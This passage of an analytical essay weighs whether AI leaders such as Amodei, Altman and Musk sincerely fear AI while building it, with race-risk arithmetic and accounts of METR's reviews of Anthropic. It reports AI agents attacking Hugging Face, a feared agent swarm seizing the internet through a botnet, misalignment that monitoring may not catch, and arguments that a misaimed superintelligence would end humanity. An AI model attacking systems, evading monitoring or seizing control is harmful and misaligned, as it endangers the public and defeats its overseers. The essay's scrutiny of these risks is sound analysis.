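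Mensch also competes with the people he criticises, so if self-interest is a reason to doubt Altman's alarm, it is about as much a reason to doubt Mensch's calm. Constantin reported in *A cover for the negligence* (2026) that Mensch has no plans to slow Mistral down and expects its next model to narrow the American lead "very significantly". An agreed slowdown or a costly licence would hurt a company trying to catch up. Hogg notes that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might also explain some of his readiness to dismiss the danger.

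### What the richest companies say

The standard reply to the charge that the warnings are a strategy is that the companies with the most to gain from AI mostly play down the danger. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, each worth more than a trillion dollars. The market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If talk of extinction helped such companies, their leaders should have been talking about it constantly.

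Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk said outright that AI threatened human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, though his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation but did not answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google, however, conceded that humanity might one day lose control of the technology.

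The pattern still partly held in September 2026. On the day Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a San Francisco conference, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Google is now harder to classify, because Hassabis, who co-founded its DeepMind laboratory, publicly agreed with Amodei.

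All this is a good answer to a charge against the digital giants, but a weak one to a charge against OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft has Windows and Office to sell, whereas a young laboratory with large losses has to persuade investors that its future machines will change everything. Companies in different positions can profit from different messages, so we can infer little from Nadella's calm about why Altman was alarmed. The giants have also invested in the laboratories (Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic), and can profit from the excitement the laboratories create without adding to it.

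In October 2024, as Anthropic grew, Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, partly to correct his reputation as a prophet of doom. He evidently thought that this reputation did some harm. A critic can still say that alarm helps a laboratory at the start but not later. Changing the message would then be a sensible strategy, but if both alarm and optimism can count as self-serving, it is hard to say what record would clear anyone.

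### What warnings brought in 2026

Some executives asked for less alarm in 2026. After a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". He said the industry had to explain better why AI would be good for people. Gizmodo's writer objected to hearing this from a company whose chief executive had spoken of the end of the world, and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* makes the same complaint.

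OpenAI's change of tone is poor evidence about why its leaders gave their earlier warnings. It looks like a strategy of sounding alarmed when that is useful and reassuring when it isn't, but an attack on Altman's home is reason enough to want calmer talk, whatever the company's leaders believed before. The calmer tone also didn't last, since Altman was supporting a slowdown by September. The episode is good evidence that warnings can be dangerous to the people who give them.

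The government's action in June is a stronger test because it took a company's best products off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down worldwide. The government used export controls, which it had never before enforced against access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, an American law and national security publication. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the White House had shortly before issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Anthropic got its models back on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto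 licensing system. By October the government had still not published its rules.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's April warning about Mythos led to the government's June order against the company. The Center for American Progress recounts the two events in sequence, but an earlier dispute could also explain the order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that no American company had received before, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic and reports speculation that the earlier dispute was the reason.

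Even if the April warning did lead to the order, the harm to Anthropic doesn't prove that its motive was pure, since it may have hoped for publicity and misjudged the government. The events of June do weaken the idea that companies have little to lose by issuing warnings. They also show how risky it would be to seek regulation for protection, since the government decides which companies it restricts. A licensing system might still protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller American rivals in the long run, so the suspicion of political gain remains.

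In September the suspicion reached court. On the 12th Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

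The suit points to the most plausible way a slowdown could make money. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model, mainly to stop customers from leaving for the other. If both skip the model, each saves $5 billion and keeps its customers, but if only one skips it, that company loses customers to the other. A joint slowdown can therefore raise profits even though slowing down alone would lower them. An executive frightened of AI would also want a joint slowdown, for fear that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The plaintiffs themselves cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their evidence of an agreement, as Huamani describes it, is largely public statements, which show what the executives wanted but not why they wanted it.

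Emil Michael of the Pentagon warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. Trump called efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, but he also asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, strongly enforced, would bankrupt them. That question counts against his conspiracy claim. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, wrote that companies should stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". The word "purely" makes his criticism easy to defend, since hardly anyone's motives are.

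Sacks also proposed a nearly fair test of whether the companies mean their warnings. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he told the laboratories to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. OpenAI gave up revenue and let its rivals go ahead without it. The decision may also have saved it from lawsuits and embarrassment, but it is stronger evidence of real concern than speeches are.

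### Motive and truth

Suppose, at worst, that Altman would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, because warnings are profitable. His warning would then be worthless as evidence, and someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% would have no reason to raise or lower that figure. Now suppose he would certainly warn if the danger were real, and would warn half the time if it weren't. Out of 100 such cases, the 10 with real danger would produce 10 warnings and the other 90 would produce 45, so the danger would be real in 10 of the 55 cases with a warning, or about 18%. A partly self-interested warning is therefore still evidence of danger, though weaker evidence than an honest one.

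The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to everyone in the dispute, including Huang, who sells chips to AI companies and benefits when they build quickly. It is also a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on an executive's word. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, studied how Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In September, an Anthropic researcher gave up a job to say that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

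Mensch himself has given a warning that helps sell Mistral's services. In the CNBC interview, he said that AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and added that Mistral provides its business customers with systems for monitoring them. The warning is also true, and a customer who switched the monitoring off because Mensch profits from it would be making a mistake.

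## Can someone sincerely fear AI and still build it?

When Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, Quartz described it as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". That is the hypocrisy charge in one line. Spelled out as an argument, it has two premises:

1. Someone who believes that a technology may destroy humanity ought not to build it.
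2. Amodei, Altman and Musk say they believe this about AI, and they build it.

So either they don't believe what they say, or they are acting wrongly.

Critics often infer one of these conclusions from the other. If the three men don't believe their warnings, they are lying, as the strategy charge claims. But they could be acting wrongly and still be honest. A smoker who tells his children that smoking kills isn't lying to them. He smokes out of weakness or addiction, not because he doubts the warning. The literal *pyromane*, who acts on a compulsion, is in much the same position.

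The builders reject the first premise. They think a person can fear a technology and believe it will be less dangerous if he helps build it.

### The builders' defence

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important for a leading research institution to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project and help it if that project came close to AGI first. Both statements assume that somebody will build AGI and leave open only who that will be.

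Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

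In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that powerful AI is inevitable. He writes that the recipe is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposes denying those countries advanced chips for a few years so that the democracies can use their lead to build more carefully. He also thinks humanity's odds are good, and disputes that AI will inevitably turn on people or that theory alone can show this to be probable.

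In January Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was calling for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

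This change of mind weakens his defence. If Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis would all like to slow down together, then "others will build it anyway" partly describes their own failure to reach an agreement, and only the part about authoritarian countries is beyond their control.

### When joining a race lowers the risk

The defence can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose a careless laboratory will build superintelligence, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful laboratory could build it with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and would have an even chance of finishing first if it joined the race. But its entry would make both laboratories hurry, which raises the risk whichever one wins.

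| The careful laboratory | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless one wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Joins, and nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Joins, and haste raises both risks by a fifth | 12% | 24% | 18% |
| Joins, and haste raises both risks by half | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |

Joining lowers the total as long as haste raises the risks by less than a third, since 15% increased by a third is 20%. Amodei's race to the top would raise that limit. If the careless laboratory copied enough safeguards to cut its own risk to 14%, the total without haste would be 12%, and joining would help unless haste raised the risks by more than two-thirds.

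Nobody knows the real figures. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has navigated this tension imperfectly.

Another problem is that the founders trust themselves more than their rivals. Musk has said he meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. Amodei's group left OpenAI to build more carefully, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to the others. If three founders each put their own laboratory's risk at 10% and their rivals' at 20%, at least two of them are wrong. Each can sincerely believe that joining the field lowers the risk, even as together they raise it.

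### Musk

Musk's case is the hardest to settle with a single answer to the charge. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. The next year he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit. He later left, and in 2024 he sued it. According to Silicon UK, he alleged that OpenAI had moved too far from its non-profit origins, and OpenAI replied that he had known about and supported its commercial plans.

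Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the publication of the pause letter, which he signed, and announced the company that July. At a conference in Paris in June, he said that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on the record, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. He also warned there of a possible catastrophe but said that a good outcome was more likely.

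None of this is strictly inconsistent. A government can propose a disarmament treaty, expect other countries to refuse, and meanwhile keep building weapons. But signing the letter required no sacrifice from Musk, because his company, founded that month, could not have passed the letter's GPT-4 threshold within six months anyway. The pause would have held back his rivals and given him time to catch up.

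Elon Musk probably does think AI is dangerous, because he was warning about it years before he had an AI company to promote. There is a stronger case that he acts wrongly than that he lies, since xAI lowers the risk only if it is more careful than its competitors or makes them more careful. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading laboratories usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. xAI published the report the following month.

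### People who believe in the fire

No AI-risk writer seems to have answered Ganascia by name in French or English. But several have discussed the same charge, and some make it more forcefully than he does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers train today's AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose precisely which aims a system ends up with. They say a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would not survive. They want an international ban on building one.

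If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, both laboratories in the example above have a close to 100% risk of causing disaster. The careful one would then achieve almost nothing by winning, and joining the race would only bring the disaster sooner. So Yudkowsky and Soares can condemn Amodei without calling him a liar. They agree with half of Ganascia's accusation, that these tech leaders are starting fires, but their reason is that they think the danger is real. They also disagree with him about the remedy, since Ganascia opposed even a six-month pause.

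Amodei replies that this kind of pessimism mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out wrong. He cites his own researchers' findings that models have many humanlike motives and do not pursue one goal with total consistency. This is a serious argument, but it is harder to rely on since agents that Amodei himself likened to a "fanatically devoted collective" attacked Hugging Face in July. Experience of building AI is also an awkward credential in this dispute, because it belongs mostly to people who decided to build it.

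Yoshua Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it was unacceptable, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Amodei can answer that people would also die because of delay, and he does mention that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI could cure most diseases, the two death tolls would be closer than they look. But this comparison leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Nor has anyone asked those eight billion people whether they accept the risk, as a surgeon would ask a patient before a risky operation.

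By Bengio's standard, every row of the table is unacceptable, including the one in which the careful laboratory stays out, because he is mostly judging the whole race. Amodei is mostly judging what one company should do when the others won't stop. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic's existence lowers a risk that nobody should be taking. Google's Sundar Pichai made a similar point about the 2023 pause, which he called "sort of a collective action problem".

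Bengio has also kept building AI, in a way that the first premise would have to allow. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to develop AI that does not act on its own and can help keep companies' systems safe. A frightened researcher therefore had an alternative to joining the race or leaving the field, though $30 million doesn't buy much influence in it.

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is closer to Ganascia's worry about corporate power. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that even if Amodei is sincere, that is no reason to let him set the pace of AI development.

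### How sincere builders would behave

A tech leader might write a frightening essay about AI out of sincere fear or to sell a product. To tell which, we need to see the leader give up money or control in ways that someone who only wanted to sell would avoid. Letting critics inspect the company and publish their findings would count, as would promising to stop under stated conditions. A company that meant its warnings would also protect employees who bring it bad news.

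OpenAI's record on the last of these is poor, or at least disputed. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of its safety-focused staff had left in the months up to August 2024. Jan Leike, one of the most senior to leave, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

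*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three say in their letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

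Both accounts could be partly true, because someone doing safety work can still break a confidentiality rule. A company would have reasons to guard its secrets whether it feared AI or cared only about beating its rivals. Without knowing what Korbak told METR, outsiders can't infer much about OpenAI's motives. The likely effect is easier to judge, since the three researchers said they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement, and an evaluator learns less from employees who are afraid to talk.

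Anthropic's dealings with METR are more informative. In May METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic kept inviting METR back, whereas a firm that only wanted reassuring quotations would have looked for a gentler evaluator. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that on 15 October Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis.

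Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR's reviewers, working only from the company's internal version of the report, agreed as a best guess (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut parts of it, and did neither.

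Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk and often criticises the company, was grateful for the candour, noting in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed alarming things it did not have to. Such disclosures support Anthropic's sincerity, though not its competence.

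METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. On the same day, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this acceleration with the calls for a slowdown. Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown, not for Anthropic to slow down alone, but the acceleration still gives critics a strong illustration of the *pompier pyromane*.

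In October the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed several such contrasts, and Amodei answered him at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Calvin pointed to $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with choices that had cost the company money: supporting a Californian safety law, adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying Mythos, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, and said the policy change gave the company flexibility it needed.

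Amodei's list is good evidence that he believes his warnings, because he probably wouldn't have done everything on it if he thought the danger was imaginary. The abandoned commitment matters more to whether he is acting rightly. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but a company under commercial pressure can more easily put off that conclusion if it hasn't decided in advance what would justify it. In November he proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and described Anthropic's own first steps in that direction as voluntary.
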